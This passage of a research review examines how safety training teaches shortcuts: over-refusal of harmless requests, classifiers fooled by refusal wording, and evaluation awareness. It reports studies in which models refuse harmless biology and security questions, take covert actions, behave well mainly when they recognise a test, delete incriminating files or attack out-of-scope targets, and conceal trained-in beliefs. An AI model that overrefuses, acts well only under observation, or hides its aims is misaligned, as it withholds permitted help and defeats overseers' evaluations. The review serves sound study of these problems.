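The counter-examples alone reduced over-refusal by more than half but nearly doubled the formatting gap. They made sensitive words less useful for predicting when to refuse, but left formatting as useful as before. Adding the consistency training removed most of the gap and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. With supervised fine-tuning, the counter-examples widened the gap only from 12.8 to 14.4 points, so the size of the effect depends on the training method.

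With supervised fine-tuning, counter-examples built around the most influential words lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%, while those built around random words lowered it to 35.3%. Safe responses fell from 90.2% to 85.9% with the influential words and to 80.2% with the random ones. Much of the reduction in over-refusal may therefore come from including any harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while careful word selection mainly limits the loss of safety.

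Liu and colleagues also tested three other kinds of attack, which the models with both parts of the remedy resisted better than the standard models did. The researchers take this as confirmation that the models had not switched to other shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong, because three attacks can reveal only the shortcuts they exploit. Even with both parts of the remedy, the model refused 31% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 1.7% before safety training.

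### Classifiers around the model

Many developers also use safety classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for harmful content. These classifiers can learn shortcuts from their training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined one widely used dataset in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful". Classifiers trained on such data tended to treat refusal-like wording as a sign of safety, even when the answer as a whole was harmful. Two classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe answers were much less affected.

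Switching off a small set of internal components in seven classifiers reduced the resulting errors by about 79% on average, from 16.4% of harmful answers to 3.4%. The classifiers' general accuracy hardly changed, and they could still recognise real refusals. This remedy takes less compute than many others because it needs no retraining, but some errors remained. Weakening a shortcut may not be enough by itself. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that classifiers relied too heavily on keywords, and concluded that developers must also encourage them to use the intended features.

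Developers can make models safer without causing over-refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests while still helping with harmless security work. These results come from the developers' own tests, which may not include the harmless words that trigger refusals.

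Users also deal with the whole system, including any classifiers around the model, so a biologist with a harmless question could get a refusal even if the model itself would have answered. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes very low over-refusal on subjects such as wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% for Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester found that the system handed about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model.

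## Training against deception and sensitivity to signs of a test

Refusal training can make a model react to harmless words, and training against deception may similarly make it react to signs of a test. Developers mostly train and test honesty in invented scenarios, such as one in which a company's emails give the model a chance to delete evidence before an inspection. A model that behaves well in these scenarios may have become more honest, or it may have learned to behave well when a situation looks like a test. The evidence so far suggests that both happen, in proportions that vary between models and scenarios.

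### Different models with the same score

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Signs of a test, such as a made-up company or an unusually convenient temptation, are a spurious feature here. They accompany the rewards for honesty during training, but the model should be honest whether or not they are present. A model's overall rate of misbehaviour is

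misbehaviour rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

where a is the share of situations that the model takes for tests, m₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those, and m₀ is its rate in the rest. In the table, the values of a, m₁ and m₀ are invented, and the last column assumes that nothing in real use looks like a test.

| Model | a in tests | m₁ | m₀ | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
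| Before training | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| More honest everywhere | 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Honest only when it recognises a test | 98% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Some of both | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |

The three trained models get the same test score, but one of them is as dishonest in use as it was before training. This is a distribution shift like the one in Waterbirds, because signs of a test are common in tests and rare in use. To tell the models apart, researchers have to change those signs, or the model's recognition of them, while keeping the incentive to deceive the same.

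### The anti-scheming study

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written principles and reason from them before it acts. The principles prohibited covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose.

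Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% (the test rates in the table above). But mentions of tests also became more common in the models' reasoning after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen a model's belief that it was being tested, and more common when they weakened that belief. They could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

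The result on unfamiliar scenarios is evidence that the training worked, though those scenarios were also tests and may have contained the same signs of a test. The altered reasoning is evidence against the second row of the table, where awareness makes no difference. It can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, because telling them apart requires knowing how the models behave in real use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

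### Awareness from ordinary training

Evaluation awareness can also increase without training against deception. In a follow-up for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3 during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it had probably just become more inclined to think about tests.

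They also measured metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model. The table compares a late checkpoint from that stage with the released o3, which had been through OpenAI's usual safety training but not the experimental anti-scheming training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
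| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Test where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Records that the model has a reason to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

So safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. Even for the last row, which looks like a clear success, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

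Researchers can compare open models at every stage of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They used it to separate ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. In two Olmo models, the probe partly worked before fine-tuning. It improved after supervised fine-tuning and stayed about the same through preference fine-tuning and reasoning training.

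However, benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. Its score for a prompt also hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, and for most of the six models in the study, the correlation was no higher than for a random direction. Yet adding the probe's direction to a model's activity made mentions of a test more common in the four models tested this way. In the Olmo models, this effect grew with each stage of training. A feature's influence on the output can therefore grow even when the feature stays equally easy to read. These experiments did not measure whether the models behaved honestly.

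### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more direct experiment on whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were more active in the final model than in an early snapshot. Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, along with other directions related to testing, and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

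One set of 100 scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, though most had a smaller effect or none. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the increase. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction for testing. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, in which case ignoring the transcripts that mention a test would not solve the problem.

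Suppressing recognition of the test raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even with recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

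Later training also seems to have made the model depend less on recognising tests to behave well, even though the final model recognised them more strongly. Suppressing that recognition caused much more misbehaviour in the early snapshot than in the final model, and in some cases more than in Sonnet 4. This is good evidence for the "some of both" row in the table, with two reservations. Suppression may leave some recognition intact, which would understate the dependence, or it may damage the model's reasoning, which would overstate it. When the altered model deleted the files, it showed none of the reasoning that usually comes before such an action.

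### Changing beliefs about the grader

A model's behavior might also depend on its predictions of what a grader will reward, whether or not it reasons about tests. In reinforcement learning, the grader is the process that scores the model's answers. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced the same choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

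| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This measures reliance fairly directly, because only the beliefs change. The prompt also doesn't state the grader's preference, which a model might recognise as a sign of a test. However, the documents changed beliefs about both the leadership and the grader. The grader more likely explains the growing gap, because in a separate comparison on coding style, sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise during training, while sensitivity to differences between other parties changed little.

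The result shows why training against deception might fail, but it does not show that such training causes the problem, because neither checkpoint had any safety training. A model that already aims to please its grader can respond to a penalty for lying by learning that this grader penalizes lies. Højmark and colleagues point out that this would leave the model's underlying preferences unchanged, and that such a model could score as well as an honest one throughout training.

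### Why a model might respond to the cue

A change in behaviour under testing doesn't prove that a model is scheming. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. When this recognition was suppressed, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own goals.

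Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that models may be acting as they think safety researchers expect. When told they were in real use and asked whether the situation was an evaluation, several models still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher increased that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them more sensitive to such cues. If this is right, preference training that rewards agreement could make models more responsive to signs of a test, even if the training contains no scenarios about deception.

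The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. In one of the measures, the models were told to write code differently if they suspected an evaluation, which shows that they can detect the cue but not that they use it unprompted. Baek and colleagues also found that their analysis of internal features could not distinguish sycophancy from scheming. A test score is misleading if the behaviour changes when the cue disappears, whatever the motive.

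### Measurements on newer models

How often a model mentions tests no longer reliably shows how often it recognises them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did, but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. The measured rates also depend on the conditions. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 as 27.7%, and Astra's as 41.1% at the same reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, partly because of this awareness.

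Experiments that suppress test recognition are more informative, and their results on a later Claude model resemble those on Sonnet 4.5. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made that model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So newer models still depend on recognition to some extent, but they behave fairly well without it. It is hard to say whether this dependence has declined from one model to the next, because the scenarios and the strength of suppression differ between reports.

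Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, these tests overstate the danger. The institute had not yet established whether Astra limits its attacks in this way. It noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before taking such actions.

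### Tests built from real work

One way to reduce the distribution shift is to make tests more like real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares real coding sessions with three kinds of test. Probes of the model's activity could distinguish fully invented conversations from real sessions, but could not do the same for tests derived from real sessions. When researchers asked the model to rate how realistic each transcript was, its ratings distinguished the derived tests from real sessions somewhat better than the probes did, but failed to distinguish invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. The two measures therefore differ on which tests are most realistic, but fully invented conversations were the easiest to recognise on both.

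OpenAI used a similar approach for Astra. Its researchers took 54,218 coding tasks from employees' past sessions and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, with simulated tool responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When the researchers excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

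This is some of the best evidence that a newer model's improvement goes beyond recognising tests, because the tasks came from real work and the gap did not shrink when cases where the models showed awareness of being tested were excluded. However, it covers only awareness that the models put into words, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

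Realistic test environments may not keep models from recognizing tests of the most dangerous situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes test awareness that comes from the artificial environment, which testers can improve, from test awareness that comes from the task itself. Many of the risks that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model given such a task would have good reason to suspect a test even if every file and email looked real.

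## How to check a model before and after safety training

To find out whether safety training changed a model's reliance on a feature, a tester needs a second model that did not have the training but is otherwise as similar as possible. The most direct check is to alter the feature in the input and compare how much each model's accuracy falls. Examining the models' internals can help explain the result or suggest features to test, but the findings are easier to misread.

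### Matched models and random seeds

The two models should have the same architecture, starting weights, data and number of updates, so that only the safety training differs. For language models, the control should get the same amount of further training on similar text, without the part meant to make the model safe. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows this principle when comparing internal features. Changes that come from training on a particular subject cancel out, leaving those specific to the harmful training data.

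Each kind of model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because even two models from ordinary training can rely on different features. Using the same seeds for both kinds gives pairs of models that start from identical weights. Repeating all of a large language model's training is usually too expensive, but developers can often repeat the safety training from the same pretrained model. Doing so measures only the variation that arises during safety training.

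### Breaking the cue

Suppose a tester has one set of pictures in which the background matches the bird, and a second set with the same birds on the opposite background. The accuracies below are invented averages over five training runs of each kind.

| Model | Cue intact | Cue broken | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 10% |
| After safety training | 70% | 57% | 13 points | 18.6% |

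The relative drop is the absolute gap divided by the accuracy with the cue intact. Both are worth reporting because the treated model was less accurate to begin with. The treated model did worse than the baseline on both measures. Its accuracy fell by 13 points, but it would have fallen by only 7, to 63%, if it had lost the same share of its right answers as the baseline. If its accuracy had instead fallen to 62%, its absolute gap of 8 points would have been smaller than the baseline's, but its relative drop of 11.4% would have been larger. A tester's conclusion about which model did worse would then have depended on which measure they reported.

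The accuracy expected from random guessing also affects the comparison. With two classes it is 50%, so the baseline lost 9 of its 40 points above guessing (22.5%), while the treated model lost 13 of its 20 (65%). With a thousand classes it is only 0.1%, so subtracting it makes almost no difference.

Whether the 4-point difference between the gaps means anything depends on how much the gaps vary from run to run. Suppose the baseline runs had gaps of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points, and the treated runs had gaps of 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16. The variances are 2.5 and 5, so the standard error of the difference is

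√(2.5/5 + 5/5) ≈ 1.2 points

The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 7 points, so the treated models probably do rely more on the background. If the standard deviations were twice as large, the interval would be about −2 to 10, and the same averages would be weak evidence of a difference. Using more test pictures would measure each model more precisely but would not reduce the variation between runs.

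If there are several classes, the tester can also count how many errors match the class that usually goes with the new background. Reliance on the background should mostly cause errors of this kind, while clumsy editing should cause errors of all kinds. As a further control, the tester can make a harmless edit of the same sort, such as the same-class background swaps used to measure the background gap in ImageNet-9.

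### What a probe adds

If a model's accuracy no longer falls when the cue breaks, the model may have lost the feature or stopped using it. To help tell these apart, the tester can train the same kind of probe on the model from before safety training and the model from after, and compare how well the probes recover the feature.

Gao and colleagues found that their probes still recognised a deleted CIFAR-10 class after random-label unlearning, and they traced the cause to the output layer. In a fully trained network, the output weights for a class usually point in the same direction as the average features of its pictures. After unlearning, the weights for the deleted class pointed elsewhere, but the features of its pictures still formed a distinct cluster.

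In a further test, the unlearning methods could change only the output layer. With random labels, accuracy on the deleted class was still 0%, and accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when the method could change the whole network. So a network can pass the usual tests of unlearning while its internal features stay the same.

A probe reveals this, but its score has to be compared with that of a retrained network. Probe accuracy on 20 classes deleted from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, was 58% after random-label unlearning and 30% after retraining without those classes.

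Lower probe accuracy on a deleted class isn't always better. Gao and colleagues proposed tying each class's output weights to its average features, which stops a method from hiding a class by changing only the output layer. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, this lowered probe accuracy on the deleted class to 31%, compared with 77% for a retrained network. That is a success if the aim is to remove the class from the features, but not if the aim is to match the retrained network.

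Even with a well-chosen reference, finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The output layer may not respond to the feature at all, or it may still respond when the feature is strong enough.

### Amplifying what is left of a shortcut

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, try to distinguish these two cases. Their test takes the features just before a network's output layer, strengthens whatever remains of the shortcut, and passes the result to the original output layer. For Waterbirds, it works as follows:

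1. **Find a direction.** Within each class of bird, the tester subtracts the average features of pictures on land from those of pictures on water. This gives a direction u for the background. Beforehand, the tester removes half of the variation along the direction that separates the two classes, so that u mostly reflects the background and not the bird.
2. **Check it.** The test skips a class unless the two backgrounds are at least half a standard deviation apart along u and each has at least 20 pictures.
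3. **Amplify it.** For a new picture with features h, in a class with average features μ, the tester computes

h′ = h + β × (the part of h − μ that lies along u)

With the default β = 2, the background component becomes three times as large. Suppose an image of a water bird on land has a component of −0.5, where negative means land, and the network's score for "water bird" is 0.4. Amplification changes the component to −1.5. If the output layer's weight on this direction is 0, the score stays at 0.4. If the weight is 0.6, the score falls to −0.2 and the answer changes to "land bird".

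Lu and Ji tested ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, on CelebA (hair colour, correlated with sex) and on SpuCoDogs (small or big dogs, correlated with indoor or outdoor scenes). They adapted four unlearning methods to suppress the correlation instead of deleting pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after amplification, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
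|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Retrained on balanced groups | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| Retraining the last layer | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
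| SalUn, adapted | 20.6 → 7.8 | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 |
| SSD, adapted | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

Probes recovered the spurious feature within each class about equally well from treated and ordinary networks. Their average accuracy was 84.6% for treated networks and 85.0% for ordinary ones on Waterbirds, 77.4% and 77.6% on CelebA, and 95.2% and 95.1% on SpuCoDogs.

The CelebA results are the most informative. Five of the treated networks had a worst-group accuracy between 81% and 83% before amplification, so they would look about equal on the usual test. After amplification, their accuracy ranged from 33% to 59%. The networks retrained on balanced groups lost at most 3 points on any dataset, which suggests that their output layers had largely stopped responding to the shortcut.

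When Lu and Ji amplified random directions instead, worst-group accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less on average, so the effect isn't just the result of disturbing the features. But its size depends heavily on the settings. On CelebA, the average drop was 32 points with the default settings, 4 with β = 0.25, and 2 when they removed all the variation along the class direction instead of half. The test is therefore better for comparing models under the same settings than for measuring how likely a shortcut is to return.

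Some of the figures also need caution. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is only 11.8%, so it can't fall much further, and its small drop doesn't show that the shortcut is weak. The result for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds can't be entirely right. With two classes, every error on a picture that breaks the correlation matches the shortcut. Lu and Ji report that the rate of such errors rose from 17.2% to 55.4%, which would put worst-group accuracy at 44.6% or lower, not 72.1%.

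In a further experiment, researchers added date stamps to skin-lesion photographs, mostly those showing melanoma. After amplification, worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points with last-layer retraining but stayed largely stable with balanced retraining. The method needs labels for both the class and the cue, so people can use it to check a cue such as a date stamp only if they already suspect it. Even if accuracy drops only slightly, a nonlinear change or a change in another layer could still bring the shortcut back.

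### Comparing language models from the inside

Safety training could change a language model's response to almost any property of a text, so researchers look for changes in its internal activity, which is called model diffing. The simplest version subtracts the model's activity before training from its activity after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averages the results. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activity makes it produce text like its fine-tuning data. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista.

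An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. But these test models were trained on a narrow range of data, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the signal. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on ordinary safety training, which covers many subjects.

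An average difference also mixes together everything that has changed. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the activity into features by learning to rewrite it as

activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature in a large learned dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly from the texts on which it is most active.

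Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this to study a side effect of fine-tuning. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that could elicit such answers, and measured the change in the average strength of each of 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered the model with each, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. Adding one of these, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

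This is strong evidence because it works in both directions, and because the researchers also fine-tuned models on correct advice, which did not cause the problem. However, they already knew what behaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it, while a developer checking for an unknown side effect has neither advantage.

### False differences in crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each model. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the original model appears to be new in the fine-tuned one.

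A feature can look new after training even though the base model already had it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were not specific to it. A crosscoder gives each feature a direction in each model, and the training loss penalises the length of both directions. If a feature matters only a little in the base model, the loss may be lower when its direction there is zero. The crosscoder can also build the same concept from other features in the base model, which makes a shared concept look new.

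To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiples of a feature's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activity and the chat model's, then divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Another type of crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features and does not penalise length, avoided most of the false differences.

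They then added features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With the newer crosscoder, adding the half of the selected features that looked most specific to chat removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. Some of these features responded to harmful requests or stereotypes, so the method can find changes relevant to safety.

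A crosscoder can also miss a lot. Over whole answers, all the features together removed only 59% of the difference, and the activity that the crosscoder failed to represent contained at least as much information about the difference as the features did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Over-refusal may happen because an existing feature for danger has started responding to harmless words.

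Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the features that only one model had, but generally produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves space for differences, and found relevant features in all ten of its test models, compared with six for an earlier method. The test models were again narrowly fine-tuned, which may make the task too easy.

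The text used for the comparison can also create differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes reducing this problem by adapting an autoencoder in stages, first to the new text with the old model, then to the new model with the old text, and finally to the new text and new model together. This helps separate features that reflect unfamiliar text from those that fine-tuning changed.

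### Testing whether the feature matters

Whatever the method finds, a tester still has to change the feature and observe the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that an autoencoder's feature can point in exactly the right direction for a known concept and still fail to affect the output as its label implies. The test can also go wrong. In one check, steering in the wrong direction produced an effect of exactly zero, which looked like evidence that the feature did nothing.

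Steering results also depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on one model's activity and steered the model with features from each. The effects varied between seeds by more than the benefit that researchers might report from such an experiment. On average, the features also worked less well than the difference between two groups' average activity. That experiment tested only one target in an astronomy model. In language models, according to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders can steer about as well as a light form of fine-tuning if researchers choose the labels differently. A failed steering test may therefore mean that the feature has the wrong label.

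### A cue nobody thought to test

A shift is hardest to detect when it involves a cue that no one thought to test. One way to find such shifts is to have another model look for differences in the answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, gave two models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described how they differed. A second language model then used that description to judge which of the two models had written new answers. The researchers kept only descriptions that passed a statistical test, corrected to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%.

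The method worked well on large, planted changes. When the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, at least one description identified the persona in every run, even though the researchers had left out the prompts about that persona. The method also found side effects that a standard test had missed. After the researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, its answers to yes-or-no personality questions hardly changed, but its longer answers kept drifting to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Some of the edited facts were about those places.

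The results for unlearning were less clear. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a version that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from the personality prompts passed the test, but about 10 of 50 passed from prompts that asked the models to complete statements about people and other subjects. The unlearned model more often left blanks or gave wrong facts. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A tester who used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects.

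Rare triggers are a bigger problem. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the word that causes a failure, a random set of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including such a prompt. The statistical test shows only that these two models differ. To attribute the difference to unlearning in general, the researchers would need several unlearned models and several controls.

Comparing probabilities can detect some changes that don't appear in the answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and subtracted their logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. At each position, they recorded the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then found which tokens had been recorded most often.

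They tried this on a Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, which it had then been trained to conceal. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Chocolate" was among the most frequent tokens, and the full list pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Using Spanish or multilingual text also revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, so this method depends on the choice of text, though less than a direct test does.

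That is a good result for a search with no prior suspicion, but it missed about two thirds of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues also matched tokens to beliefs using the full list. Without that list, an auditor who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "calcium" would know which subjects to investigate, but not what the model had learned about them.

### Predicting which cue a model will learn

Developers can also try to predict the shortcut before training. Suppose all the code in a dataset is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A classifier meant to recognise code could learn to recognise Spanish instead, and testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which it has learned. Researchers ran this experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They found that a single number for each feature, its feature strength, predicted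 most of the results:

log-odds of following A instead of B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

This works much like chess ratings. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the predicted log-odds would be 5, or odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of language. The researchers predicted the winner of each pair using strengths calculated without that pair. They were correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

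The ranking is worrying for safety training because language and altered spelling (such as "3" for "e") were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. If the harmful examples in a training set share a style or format, a model will probably learn that first. On the clear-cut pairs tested with both methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO favoured the same features. In a larger model, harmfulness competed more strongly with other features, and naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped a fine-tuned model learn it. Naming the feature did little for probes, whose ranking of features only partly matched that of fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.63). A probe trained to detect lying could therefore learn a different shortcut than a fine-tuned classifier would.

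The predictions are least useful when two features are about equally strong. In about 40% of those fine-tuning runs, the model gave nearly the same answer to everything, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature it learned in some cases, which can't be explained by assigning each feature a single strength. The main experiments used perfectly correlated features, but most real correlations have exceptions. Adding examples that broke the correlation helped, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data.

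Feature strength can rank a list of cues, but someone has to compile the list first. Chen and colleagues counted the first word of every question in the training data, which led them to find that "Share" triggered refusals.
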